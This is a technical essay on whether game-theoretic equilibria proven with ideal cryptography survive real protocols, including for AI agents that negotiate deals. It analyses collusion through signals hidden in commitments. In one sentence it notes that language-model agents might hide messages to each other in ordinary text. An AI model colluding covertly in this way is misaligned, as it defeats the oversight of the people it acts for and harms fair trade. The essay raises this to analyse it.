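# Do equilibria proven with ideal cryptography hold with real cryptography, and for AI agents that bargain through it?

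## Games, equilibria and the two kinds of cryptography

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, even when some of the people involved may try to cheat. Both apply when people, firms or computer programs negotiate at a distance, for instance in sealed-bid auctions or on blockchains. Game theorists who study such negotiations usually assume that the cryptography is perfect, so nobody can read a sealed bid early or forge a signature. The software that runs the negotiations uses algorithms that a player with enough computing power could break, and its users rely on the break taking too long.

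The same game therefore has two versions. The *ideal game* uses the perfect devices, and the *real game* replaces each one with a cryptographic protocol, a fixed procedure for computing and exchanging messages. Proofs that a negotiation is stable mostly concern the ideal game, but people and programs play the real one. A very small example is the easiest way to examine whether such a proof still holds in the real game.

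### The envelope game

*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a game with two players and one envelope. Player 1 chooses 0 or 1 and seals her choice in the envelope. Player 2 sees the sealed envelope and, without knowing what is in it, also chooses 0 or 1. Player 1 then either opens the envelope or destroys it. If she opens it and the two choices differ, she gets 1 and player 2 gets −1. Otherwise, she gets −1 and player 2 gets 1.

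A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player does at every point where the player might have to move, given what the player knows at that point. Player 2 moves once, without knowing the envelope's content, so he has only two plans. The cases "player 1 sealed 0" and "player 1 sealed 1" lie in the same *information set* of player 2, because he cannot tell them apart and so must act the same way in both. Player 1 makes a first choice and then needs an instruction, open or destroy, for each of the four combinations of choices that could arise, which gives her 2 × 2⁴ = 32 plans. A player may also use a *mixed* strategy, choosing among plans at random with fixed probabilities.

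Most of player 1's 32 plans are pointless. When the choices differ she should open, and when they agree she loses whatever she does. With a player 1 who opens every winning envelope, the payoffs look like this (player 1's first):

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 seals 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Player 1 seals 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The *expected payoff* of a strategy is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that player 1 seals 0 and q the probability that player 2 chooses 0. Player 1's expected payoff is then −(2p − 1)(2q − 1), and player 2's is (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

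A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own. To find the equilibrium of this game, suppose that p is above 1/2. Player 2 then does best by always choosing 0. But player 1's best response to that is always to seal 1, which contradicts the assumption about p. The same argument rules out p below 1/2, and a matching one rules out any q other than 1/2. In equilibrium, therefore, both players flip a fair coin, and player 1 opens the envelope whenever the choices differ. Each player expects a payoff of 0, and the formula still gives 0 if either one changes the odds of their coin. The equilibrium is unique, except that player 1 may do as she likes with a losing envelope.

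The payoff for destroying the envelope matters because if a destroyed envelope counted as a draw, with 0 for both players, player 1 would destroy every losing envelope and raise her expected payoff from 0 to 1/2. She can always refuse to open a digital envelope, so the ideal game must include the option to destroy it.

An *ε-Nash equilibrium* is a looser notion, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Write u_i for the expected payoff of player i, σ for the strategies that everyone plays, and (σ′_i, σ_−i) for the same strategies with only player i's replaced. The condition is then

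u_i(σ) ≥ u_i(σ′_i, σ_−i) − ε

for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′_i. With ε = 0 it is the ordinary Nash condition. Suppose player 1's coin is slightly bent, so that p = 0.55, while player 2 still flips a fair one. Player 2 now gets 0 on average but could get 0.1 by always choosing 0. Player 1 has nothing to gain, since q = 1/2. The pair of strategies is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium and not a Nash equilibrium.

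### The digital envelope

Players who meet only over a network can replace the sealed envelope with a digital version, called a *commitment*, which works in two phases. First the sender computes a string from her choice and some fresh random digits, and sends it. Later she opens it by sending extra information that lets the receiver check what the string contained. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, compare this to handing over a padlocked box and keeping the key. A commitment has to be *hiding*, meaning that the receiver cannot read the choice before the sender opens it, and *binding*, meaning that the sender cannot change the choice after sending the string.

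One of their examples uses RSA, an encryption method based on remainders. If the public numbers are 33 and 3, player 1 can commit to a 1 by picking a random odd number below 33, say 7, and sending the remainder when 7³ = 343 is divided by 33, which is 13. To commit to a 0, she would pick an even number. To open the commitment, she sends the 7, and player 2 checks the calculation. In the version of the game that Halpern and colleagues build, she "destroys" the commitment by sending a string that does not match it.

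Player 1 cannot pass off 13 as a sealed 0, because 7 is the only number from 0 to 32 whose cube leaves the remainder 13, and 7 is odd. But the same fact allows player 2 to read the commitment early, by cubing the 33 candidates until one leaves the remainder 13. In practice the public number has hundreds of digits, so he cannot finish the search. The random digits are also essential, because if player 1 used the same odd number for every 1, player 2 would recognise the commitment the second time he saw it.

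Two other tools are common in digital bargaining. *Encryption* uses a key to turn a message into a ciphertext that only someone with the right key can turn back. A *signature* is a string that the signer computes from a message with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who approved the message and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not hide the message.

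The *security parameter*, written κ, sets the size of all these tools and is roughly the length of the key. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Equilibria* that an attacker can guess a 5-bit encryption key with probability 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 32, and then read the whole message. A forger has the same odds of guessing a 5-bit signature. With 40 bits, the odds are about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

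Cryptographers want an attacker's chance of success to be *negligible*, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of κ as κ grows. A chance of 2^−κ is negligible. It is smaller than 1/κ³ from κ = 10 onwards and smaller than 1/κ¹⁰ from κ = 59 onwards, and it eventually stays below 1 divided by any other power too. A chance of 1/κ² is not negligible, even if it is small for a particular κ. In practice, one can also simply set a threshold, and Damgård and Nielsen give the example of 2⁻⁵⁰, about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion.

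The attacker's effort needs a limit too. A *polynomial-time player* takes no more steps than some fixed power of κ. If the limit is κ³ and κ = 40, the player can take 64,000 steps, while trying all 40-bit keys takes about 1.1 trillion. This definition makes no sense for a single game of fixed size, because any finite search then takes a fixed number of steps. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat the real game as a sequence of games, one for each value of κ, with the same moves and payoffs but with strings that get longer as κ grows.

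To define precisely what it means that player 2 cannot read the commitment, suppose a test takes a string and outputs either "0 inside" or "1 inside". If it outputs "0 inside" for 51 of every 100 commitments to 0 and for 49 of every 100 commitments to 1, the difference, 0.02, is the *advantage* of the test. Two families of distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if every polynomial-time test has at most a negligible advantage in telling them apart. A commitment is computationally hiding when the commitments to 0 and the commitments to 1 are indistinguishable in this sense. The scheme is therefore insecure if the advantage of such a test stays at 0.02 for every κ, but an advantage that falls like 2^−κ is allowed. The usual standard for encryption has the same form, with two messages in place of 0 and 1.

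Two distributions can be computationally indistinguishable even if they have no outcomes in common. In the RSA example, no string is a commitment to both 0 and 1, and the two kinds of commitment look alike only to someone with limited computing power. Perfect indistinguishability is much stronger. It requires the two distributions to be identical, so no amount of computing can tell them apart.

### Why no commitment is perfect on both sides

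Damgård and Nielsen give a short proof that no commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Such a commitment would protect both players against opponents with unlimited computing power, so the real game would behave like the ideal one.

Suppose player 1 commits to 0 by sending a string C. If no choice of random digits would have produced the same C from a 1, an unlimited player 2 can discover this by trying them all, even if the search takes longer than the age of the universe. He then knows that C contains a 0, so hiding fails. If some choice would have produced C from a 1, an unlimited player 1 can find it by the same kind of search and open C as a 1, so binding fails.

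The argument assumes only that each player in a two-player protocol sees everything the other sends, so it applies however the commitment works and however many messages the players exchange. The assumption fails with more than two players or over a noisy channel, and commitments that are unconditionally secure on both sides exist in those settings. Quantum communication alone does not make such commitments possible, although the simple argument does not apply to it.

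A designer can still choose which player gets the unconditional guarantee. In the cube example player 2 gets it, since player 1 has no second way to open 13. Damgård and Nielsen also describe a commitment with the guarantees reversed. In an example with small numbers, player 2 publishes 33 and 37, picks a secret number such as 2, and publishes the remainder of 2³⁷ on division by 33, which is 29. To seal a 0, player 1 takes a random number r that shares no factor with 33 and sends the remainder of r³⁷. To seal a 1, she multiplies r³⁷ by 29 before taking the remainder. If player 2 receives 16, player 1 could have sealed a 0 with r = 4 or a 1 with r = 2. Every other string she could send is also equally likely to come from a 0 or a 1, so player 2 learns nothing however long he computes.

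In this second scheme, only the difficulty of computing a second opening keeps player 1 from changing her choice. If she knew both openings, 4 and 2, she could divide 4 by 2 and get 2, player 2's secret number. So anyone who can open a commitment both ways can undo the RSA operation, and cryptographers assume that no polynomial-time player can do that with a noticeable chance of success.

In the envelope game, each scheme lets a different player win every time if that player has unlimited computing power. With the cube scheme, player 2 can work out player 1's choice from the string and copy it. With the reversed scheme, player 1 can wait for player 2's choice and then open her commitment as the opposite. The winner gets 1, whereas both players expect 0 in the ideal game.

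### What becomes of the equilibrium

Halpern and colleagues use the perfectly binding version. In the ideal game, player 2 holds a closed envelope and has no information about player 1's choice. In the real game, he holds a string that completely determines that choice, but he doesn't have enough time to work it out. Is flipping fair coins still an equilibrium for both players?

If an unlimited search counts as a strategy, this is not a Nash equilibrium, because the definition covers every strategy a player has and player 2 now has one that wins for certain. A natural repair is to admit only polynomial-time strategies. Player 2 can then run the best polynomial-time test he has on the string and choose whatever it indicates. With the test above, he matches player 1's choice 51 times in 100, so his expected payoff is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, which is the advantage of the test. Hiding guarantees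 that this payoff becomes negligible as κ grows, but not that it is ever zero, and the Nash condition allows no gain from deviating, however small.

Another difficulty is that an equilibrium consists of best responses, and polynomial-time players may not have any. Halpern and colleagues note that for every program that attacks the commitment, another may do slightly better by running slightly longer. To address this, they propose a different equilibrium concept, the *computational Nash equilibrium*, which disregards negligible gains. Psomas and colleagues propose a *pseudo-Nash equilibrium*, which compares average payoffs over many plays.

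This matters more now that software agents, programs built on AI models that act for a person or a firm, have begun to bargain over real goods. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale. Roberts's *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026) reports that Mastercard's head of product called the arrival of consumers' personal agents a "turning point". Such agents can also repeat the same bargain many times. An edge of 0.0001 of the stake per deal would not tempt a human haggler, but over a million deals it adds up to 100 times the stake.

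In the *AESP* (2026) protocol, two agents exchange offers, counter-offers, acceptances and rejections, all encrypted end to end. Once both have accepted, the software computes a hash of the last offer and can tie it to the payment. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a text, and nobody should be able to find a second text that matches it. A game theorist would probably model the exchange as a private conversation followed by terms that neither side can change. In AESP, though, both the privacy and the fixed terms hold only against opponents with limited computing power.

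Such tools are attractive because they seem to make trust unnecessary. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) argues that an economy of agents needs agreements that the parties can rely on without inspecting or trusting one another's agents. The British research funder ARIA expects the means to be available, and its *Scaling Trust programme thesis* lists more capable agents and newly practical cryptography among the trends now converging. The choice of equilibrium concept is an open question in this area too. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), asks how robust proposals for steering strategic AI agents are when the equilibrium concept changes.

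A system may also fail even when each part meets its own guarantee. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed systems through which agents agree on terms, lock money in escrow and settle, and found that a transaction can be correct at every step and still produce the wrong outcome. In one case, an escrow works as specified and pays out on an authorised approval, although the approval is poor evidence that anyone did the work. An equilibrium proof and a security proof can leave a similar gap. The first may show that no player gains by deviating when the commitment is ideal, and the second that no polynomial-time player can read a real commitment with more than a negligible advantage. These two results alone do not imply that player 2 has nothing to gain by trying to read it.

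## Writing down the ideal game and sorting its assumptions

An equilibrium proof for the ideal game can be combined with a security proof for a protocol only if both refer to the same perfect device. Cryptographers specify such a device as an *ideal functionality*, an exact description of what it accepts, what it keeps secret and what it reveals to whom. A game tree that includes a sealed envelope leaves out most of these details, so the first task is to fill them in.

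### Two devices, step by step

The ideal functionality of a commitment, as Psomas and colleagues describe it, has three steps:

1. The sender hands in a value x. The device records it and accepts no other value afterwards.
2. The device gives the receiver a receipt, which shows that the sender has handed something in and reveals nothing about x.
3. If the sender later sends the instruction "open", the device sends x to the receiver.

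Step 1 makes the device binding, and step 2 makes it hiding. No step lets the receiver or a clock force the device open, so a sender who refuses to open it, like player 1 when she destroys her envelope, breaks no rule of the device. A game in which "the envelopes open at noon" therefore uses a different device, and a security proof for ordinary commitments does not apply to it.

The game sets the penalty for refusing to open a commitment. In one example from Psomas and colleagues, player 1 commits to κ bits, player 2 guesses them, and player 1 loses 2^ℓ to him if he gets ℓ bits right. If she refuses to open, she loses 2^κ, as much as if he had guessed every bit, so refusing never helps her.

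A signature needs a different description:

1. The owner registers, and the device announces a public key in the owner's name.
2. When a message m arrives through the owner's signing input, the device records m and returns a string.
3. When anyone submits a message with a string, the device answers "valid" if it issued that string for that message, and "invalid" otherwise.

No step checks who sent m to the signing input or whether the owner had read it. A valid signature proves only that a key signed the message, so a thief or a badly instructed program that can use the key can sign messages the owner did not intend. The device will also sign both "I accept 90" and "I accept 100" within the same minute, and it does not date or deliver messages. If each player in the ideal game can accept only one offer, the players need a common record of which acceptance came first, in addition to signatures.

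### How a security proof compares the two games

Most modern security proofs compare a protocol with its ideal functionality, an incorruptible trusted party that takes the parties' inputs, computes the results and returns them. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, traces this approach to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. A protocol is secure if any damage an attacker can do in the real game, where the parties run the protocol, is damage an attacker could also do in the ideal game, where they use the trusted party. To prove this, the cryptographer builds a *simulator*, a procedure that turns any deviation in the real game into a deviation in the ideal game whose results no polynomial-time observer can tell from those of the original.

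In the envelope game, suppose player 2 deviates by running a program that examines player 1's string and then picks 0 or 1. The ideal game has no string, only a receipt, so the simulator makes a commitment to 0, gives it to the same program, and plays whatever the program picks. If the program did noticeably better on genuine strings than on this fake one, it could be used to distinguish commitments to 0 from commitments to 1, which the commitment's hiding property rules out. So, up to a negligible difference, player 2 could have done equally well in the ideal game, where his expected payoff is 0.

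Psomas and colleagues turn this into a *transfer theorem*, a proof that an equilibrium of the ideal game yields an equilibrium of a stated kind in the real one. They argue by contradiction. If a player had a deviation in the real game that looked better than the equilibrium strategy, the simulator would convert it into a deviation in the ideal game with indistinguishable payoffs. That deviation would also look better, so the ideal game would not be in equilibrium. The right definition of "looks better" depends on the equilibrium concept, but any argument of this form needs the simulator.

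It also needs payoffs that a polynomial-time observer can compute from what happens in the game. Suppose player 2 received a bonus of 1 whenever the string he held was a commitment to 1, even if nobody ever opened it. With a fair coin, he would earn 1/2 on average from real strings but nothing from the simulator's fake strings, which are all commitments to 0. The two kinds of string would still be indistinguishable, because no polynomial-time observer can tell when the bonus is due. Psomas and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring efficiently computable payoffs.

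They also give both games the same outcomes and payoffs, so a loss caused by running the protocol can't appear in the real game alone. If a seller loses money for every second that the cryptography takes, the analyst has to include that loss in the ideal game as well.

### Security when other protocols run at the same time

A protocol that is secure in isolation may fail inside a larger game. In a variant of the envelope game, both players seal their choices with the cube scheme and player 1 opens first. She sends 13, her commitment to 1. Player 2 sends 13 back as his own commitment, waits until she opens hers with 7, and then opens his with 7 too. He matches her choice every time and wins 1 per game, whereas two ideal devices would limit him to 0. Both commitments were still hiding and binding, because he never read her choice early and neither player changed a choice after sealing it.

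Canetti points out that earlier general definitions of security guaranteed that protocols could be combined safely only if no two ran at once, and that some natural protocols that meet those definitions break when two copies run together. He adds an *environment* to the definition, which represents everything outside the protocol, such as other protocols, their attackers and human users. The environment chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and can exchange information with the attacker at any moment. At the end, it guesses whether it faced the real protocol or the ideal functionality with a simulator. The protocol is *universally composable*, or UC-secure, if no polynomial-time environment can guess noticeably better than chance. Canetti proves that such a protocol can replace its ideal functionality inside any larger protocol, even with many copies running at the same time. A protocol that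 allows the copying trick above fails this test, because two ideal devices never produce matching choices on demand.

The stronger guarantee is harder to obtain. In the simulation above, player 1 may later open a 1, although the simulator gave player 2's program a commitment to 0. If the program runs in isolation, the simulator can restart it with a commitment to 1. The simulator cannot restart an environment that has already received the old string, so it would need a string that it can open as either 0 or 1, which is impossible if the commitment is binding.

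The usual solution is a *trusted setup*, in which the public numbers come from a source that neither player controls. In the reversed scheme, for example, anyone who has the secret number behind the public ones can open a string both ways. In the security proof, the simulator acts as the source and so has the secret number, which no player has in the real game. A full proof must also handle a cheating sender, which requires the simulator to read her sealed value before she opens it. UC-secure commitments therefore need a more complex design than either of the small examples.

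How much setup a protocol needs depends on how many participants follow the rules. According to *On the Composition of Secure Multi Party Protocols*, UC-secure protocols exist for every functionality, with no setup, as long as most of the parties are honest. Without an honest majority, some important functionalities, including two-party commitment, have no such protocol. A two-player bargain always falls into this second case, because one deviator is half of the participants. Its security proof will therefore assume some setup, and whoever checks the proof should find out who produced that setup.

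### Facts about the world and facts about the players

Psomas and colleagues sort the assumptions behind security proofs into two kinds. A *state-of-the-world assumption* is about facts that don't depend on the players' choices, such as that a mathematical problem is hard, that a chip resists tampering or that a trusted setup exists. A *behavioural assumption* is about what participants do, such as that most of them are honest. Their transfer theorem covers only protocols that are secure under state-of-the-world assumptions.

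The reason is that an equilibrium is itself a prediction about behaviour. If players can make the protocol fail by acting in their own interest, we can't assume that it works in order to predict how they will act. How an assumption is sorted can also depend on who the players are. "The company that generated the setup deleted the secret" is a fact about the world if the company has no interest in the bargain, but an assumption about a player if the company is one of the bidders.

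The most common behavioural assumption in digital trade concerns blockchains. A blockchain implements a *ledger*, a shared record that everyone can read and add to. Participants called miners collect the entries into blocks, stamp each block with a time and append it to the chain. Ciampi, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Tier Black-Box Blockchains and Application to Instant Layer-1 Payments*, observe that the common designs each depend on one behavioural assumption. Bitcoin depends on honest miners holding most of the computing power, while Ethereum, Cardano and Algorand depend on honest participants holding most of the stake, the coins that give them weight in the protocol.

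Psomas and colleagues use a ledger to show how a prediction can fail. In their game, a miner earns a large reward for finishing a task quickly, which is expensive, and a small reward for finishing it slowly. The block timestamps determine which one she gets. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 2, quick work costs 9, and slow work costs nothing. With an ideal ledger, the miner works slowly because she nets 2 that way and only 1 by working quickly. But Yaish, Tochner and Zohar proved in 2022 that miners on certain blockchains can manipulate the timestamps. A miner who can do this works slowly, makes the work look quick, and collects 10.

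This can happen on a ledger that is secure under an honest majority partly because the game assumes more about the ledger than that security guarantees. Psomas and colleagues say that they oversimplify it. A proof that miners agree on a permanent record does not establish that every timestamp is accurate. If the ideal functionality had let miners shift the timestamps, the profitable move would already have appeared in the ideal game.

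Better wording would not solve the whole problem, though. The Nash condition considers one deviator at a time and assumes the others keep to their strategies, so a small miner who deviates alone leaves the honest majority intact. But the ideal game takes the ledger as given, while in the real game it exists only because miners choose to run it properly. If altering the record is profitable for one miner, it may be profitable for most of them, and the security proof, which assumes an honest majority, then no longer applies. No general transfer theorem can cover this case, because the answer depends on what the miners stand to gain, which the ideal game leaves out.

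### Replacing honesty with a price

For such cases, *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) instead analyzes a game between a designer, who publishes a protocol Π, and an attacker, who sees Π and then chooses a polynomial-time attack A. The attacker may take over any number of participants, though each one can lower the attacker's payoff, and the remaining participants follow Π. The designer wants to minimize that payoff.

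To put a value on an attack, Garay and colleagues first weaken the ideal functionality on purpose. The weakened version lets the simulator commit specified breaches, such as asking for a player's secret input, and a function v assigns a payoff to every breach and a cost to every corrupted participant. The value of the attack is

u(Π, A) = min E[v],

where the minimum runs over all simulators that reproduce the attack successfully. They take the minimum because a simulator could ask for a secret that it did not need, and the attacker should get credit only for breaches that no successful simulator can avoid. If a stolen bid is worth 5, corrupting a participant costs 2, and the protocol gives up the bid only when three participants are corrupt, then the attack is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and a rational attacker stays away.

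Garay and colleagues also prove a composition theorem for this game, so a designer can work with ideal communication channels and replace them with real ones later. They needed a new theorem because earlier protocols for selfish participants assumed an ideal broadcast channel. They show that those protocols are no longer equilibria when a broadcast protocol that is secure by ordinary cryptographic standards replaces the ideal channel.

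Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018) applied the method to Bitcoin in *But Why Does It Work?* to explain why large groups of miners do not attack it, although they could assemble a majority of the computing power. In their model, miners earn rewards for the blocks they add and pay for equipment and electricity. If every block earns a fixed reward, no coalition gains by deviating, whatever its size or the price of a bitcoin. If mining is also profitable on average, honest miners have a reason to continue, and the profit motive fully replaces the assumption of an honest majority.

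With transaction fees, the result still holds if users submit enough transactions with the highest permitted fee. It fails for arbitrary fees, because a coalition with, say, two thirds of the computing power could split the chain, put the same high-fee transactions on both branches and maintain the split until it has profited from both. In that case, the result has to fall back on assuming an honest majority.

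These results depend on the list of payoffs. Badertscher and colleagues assume that attackers gain only through mining income, that mining difficulty is fixed, and that miners and users are separate people. The ledger game violates the first assumption, because its miner also collects a reward for the task. In *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, Badertscher, Lu and Zikas (2021) later found that the original payoffs led to an unnatural conclusion about double-spending, where an attacker with most of the computing power spends the same coins twice. They replaced those payoffs with ones whose predictions match observed attacks.

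Rational protocol design thus replaces an assumption about honesty with one about prices, which can at least be checked. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, likewise hold that showing an open blockchain is secure requires economic analysis as well as distributed computing. But such an analysis leaves out the bargain that people conduct on the protocol. If a contract worth millions depends on a timestamp, somebody has to redo the calculation with that money included in the miners' payoffs.

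### Players who deviate together

The Nash condition does not cover two players who act together. The transfer theorem of Psomas and colleagues has the same limit, because it only requires the protocol to be secure when a single party is corrupt.

Secret sharing, a method of splitting a secret among several holders, shows how much security can depend on the number of holders who collude. Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price is 5, and she splits it among three buyers' agents so that any two can reconstruct it. Using Shamir's method, she picks a random line such as 5 + 3x, takes remainders on division by 11, and gives the agents its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3. The agent who holds the 8 learns nothing about the price from it, even with unlimited computing power, because for every price from 0 to 10 exactly one line has that price at x = 0 and the value 8 at x = 1. But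 any two agents who compare their numbers can work out the line, and hence the price.

Cryptographers often prove security against several corrupt parties who coordinate. Such a proof helps only if the equilibrium proof also covers coalitions, and many ideal games keep coalitions weak by preventing the players from communicating. Two colluding poker players, for example, are much less dangerous if they cannot exchange signals. The real protocol may let players exchange signals by hiding them in the random choices that its messages contain.

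In the cube scheme, player 1 can seal a 1 with the odd number 7, which gives the string 13, or with 5, which gives 26. An accomplice who sees it can read an odd string as "bid low" and an even one as "stay out". With strings of realistic length, player 1 could draw random numbers until the last ten binary digits of the string encoded the message she wanted, which would take about 1,024 attempts on average. Nobody else would notice, since each of those strings is an ordinary commitment.

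*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) presents the problem as an apparent paradox. Every secure protocol needs a good deal of randomness, but wherever there is enough randomness, hidden messages are provably impossible to detect. The paper's solution is to prevent hidden messages rather than look for them. The players make all their random choices in a first phase, before anyone receives cards or other private information about the game, so a hidden message in that phase conveys nothing that accomplices could not have agreed on beforehand. During the game, all communication is by broadcast. Each player must prove that every message follows from the earlier random choices and the current move. The proof system admits only one valid proof, so honest players will accept exactly one message for any given move.

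The first phase requires physical envelopes. If a player generated his own secret keys, he could tell them to an accomplice in advance, and the accomplice could use them to read signals later. Lepinski and colleagues therefore make each key depend on unpredictable strings from the other players, who must put their sealed envelopes on the table before anyone receives one. Under a standard assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, this works for every finite game in which all actions are public.

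They also prove that these conditions are necessary. Broadcast alone is not enough for some finite games, and even with envelopes the result fails for some infinite games and for some games with private actions. Ordinary poker meets the conditions, but they rule out a version where the other players learn only how many cards a player exchanges, not which ones. The protocol also doesn't prevent physical signals, so accomplices can still communicate by winking, coughing or timing their messages.

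Parties who meet over a network can't use envelopes on a table. Alwen, Katz and colleagues (2012) note in *Collusion-Preserving Computation* that collusion-free protocols are impossible in general when every pair of parties has a direct channel. They define a stronger property, *collusion preservation*, under which a protocol gives colluding players no new means of coordination, even if they can also talk elsewhere. Solutions for networks typically route all messages through a mediator, who removes hidden signals. This is a serious drawback, because the cryptography was supposed to make a trusted intermediary unnecessary, and a dishonest mediator can let the signals through. Agents built on language models may also be able to hide messages to one another in ordinary text.

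### A checklist for the ideal game

1. Write out each device in steps, with the payoffs if someone refuses to take the next one.
2. Confirm that the security proof is for exactly this device and allows other protocols to run at the same time. Find out who produced any trusted setup.
3. Make sure that a polynomial-time observer could compute every payoff from what happens in the game, and add the costs of running the protocol if they matter.
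4. For each assumption, ask whether anyone with an interest in the outcome could make it false. If so, that choice belongs in the game, with its own payoffs.
5. Compare how many players may deviate together in the equilibrium proof and in the security proof. The smaller number is the one that counts.
6. If coalitions are a concern, list the random choices in each message and who gets to see them.

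## Testing Nash and approximate Nash equilibrium against real commitments

In the envelope game, player 2 wins half the time by guessing at random. Psomas and colleagues describe a game that is much harder for him. Player 1 picks a string of κ bits and commits to it, and player 2 tries to guess it. Player 2 gets 1 if every bit is right and −1 otherwise, and player 1 gets the opposite. Player 1 also loses by refusing to open the commitment.

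The ideal game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each of the 2^κ strings with equal probability. If player 1 favoured some strings, player 2 would guess one of those, and if player 2 favoured some, player 1 would avoid them. Player 2 wins with probability 2^−κ, so his expected payoff is −1 + 2 × 2^−κ. With κ = 20, he wins about once in a million games.

### What an attempt to break the commitment is worth

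Suppose player 1 computes the commitment c from her string x and κ random bits r, and every pair (x, r) produces a different c. Player 2 can then pick a pair, run the same computation and compare the result with c. If they match, he knows x. There are 2^κ × 2^κ = 4^κ pairs, all equally likely.

Say he tests T pairs and, if none of them matches, guesses a string that he has not tested at all. That last guess adds 2^−κ to his chance of winning, exactly as much as a blind guess would. The tests come on top of it and add

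δ = T/4^κ.

Winning instead of losing raises his payoff by 2, so the attack raises his expected payoff by 2δ. With κ = 20, one attempt adds about 1.8 × 10⁻¹². A million attempts add about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is still tiny, although they nearly double his chance of winning. Since even one attempt raises his expected payoff, uniform guessing is no longer a best response.

### Why a polynomial time limit does not restore exact equilibrium

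Even under a polynomial time limit, player 2 has no best response when player 1 plays uniformly, because a longer attack always does slightly better. For example, he gains 2κ³/4^κ from κ³ attempts, and more from κ³ + 1 or κ⁴. The uniform strategies therefore cannot form an exact Nash equilibrium.

In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015) make the same point about a player who earns 1 for breaking a ciphertext. They also construct a game where the gain from extra computing is far from negligible. Both players receive a list of puzzles, and a player is rewarded for solving more of them than the opponent. To solve a puzzle, a player must find an input that produces a given output of a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Exhaustive search takes about n steps for the first puzzle, n² for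 the second, n³ for the third and so on, where n plays the role of κ.

For each puzzle on the list, some polynomial-time program can solve it, but no single polynomial-time program can solve them all as the list grows with n. One player can therefore always gain about a point or more by switching to a slower program that solves more puzzles. If strong enough one-way functions exist, for any ε there is a game of this kind with no polynomial-time ε-Nash equilibrium.

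The result is different if the list contains only one puzzle, with an input n bits long. Two polynomial-time players who answer at random are then in equilibrium if we ignore negligible gains, because neither has a noticeable chance of solving the puzzle. Breaking a well-made commitment is like this single puzzle. A contest that rewards computing speed is more like the long list, where the gains are too large to ignore. Halpern, Pass and Reichman see a similar arms race among Bitcoin miners.

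One could instead give every program the same fixed number of steps. Player 2 would then have a best response in the guessing game, because a program can do only finitely many different things in that many steps, but the limit can remove equilibria in other games. In another game from the same paper, one player wins if two bits match and the other wins if they differ. The players then use their remaining steps to print characters, and whoever prints more gets a bonus. Choosing a bit at random takes a step. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed bit does at least as well as a random one in the first part and leaves an extra step for printing, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both bits are fixed, whoever loses the first part wants to switch, so the game has no equilibrium.

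### Unlimited computing power

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. A player 2 with unlimited computing power can test all 4^κ pairs, always find x, and raise his expected payoff from just above −1 to 1. His gain, 2 − 2^(1−κ), approaches 2 as the strings get longer. The uniform strategies still form an ε-Nash equilibrium if ε is at least that large, but since payoffs lie between −1 and 1, almost any pair of strategies would then qualify.

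This calculation assumes a perfectly binding commitment. With the reversed scheme described earlier, only player 1 can cheat. She already wins all but a fraction 2^−κ of the games, so cheating gains her at most 2^(1−κ). The ideal equilibrium therefore becomes an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2^(1−κ) (about 0.000002 for κ = 20), even if both players have unlimited computing power.

That solution does not work in the envelope game, because either player would gain 1 by breaking the commitment. When the stakes are unequal, however, a designer can give the unconditional guarantee to the player who would otherwise lose most, and rely on computational limits only to restrain a player with little to gain.

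### Polynomial-time players and bounded payoffs

Now suppose that the players are limited to polynomial time and the payoffs do not depend on κ. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, which is 2 in the guessing game. An attack that shifts a total probability of δ from worse outcomes to better ones gains at most Rδ. The security proof guarantees that δ is negligible for every polynomial-time attack.

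In the paper with the envelope game, Halpern and colleagues prove this for finite games in general by contradiction, much as in the transfer theorem described earlier. If a player could gain noticeably more in the real game, an observer could tell the two games apart by averaging the payoffs from many samples. With R = 2 and a difference of 0.001, a few million samples would be about enough.

For any fixed ε, the gain from a given attack therefore falls below ε once κ is large enough, but how large κ must be depends on the attack. An attack that makes κ¹⁵ attempts is polynomial. At κ = 40, it covers 89% of the 4^κ pairs and almost always wins, while at κ = 80 its chance of finding the right pair is about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁹. A polynomial attack with a high enough power of κ would still succeed at κ = 80. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the gain they tolerate depends on the deviation, so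 their concept is not an ε-Nash equilibrium in the standard sense.

Claiming an ε-Nash equilibrium for one particular κ requires a concrete bound, such as "no attack of at most T steps succeeds with probability above δ". With that bound, the ideal equilibrium is roughly an Rδ-Nash equilibrium among players limited to T steps. Security against polynomial-time attacks does not provide such a bound at a single κ.

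*On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, by Hubáček and Yeo, shows the same loss of exactness. In their protocol, two players lock deposits in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract publicly draws an action for each player, the players act, and each then reports whether the other complied. If a player reports that the other did not comply, the contract destroys the other's deposit.

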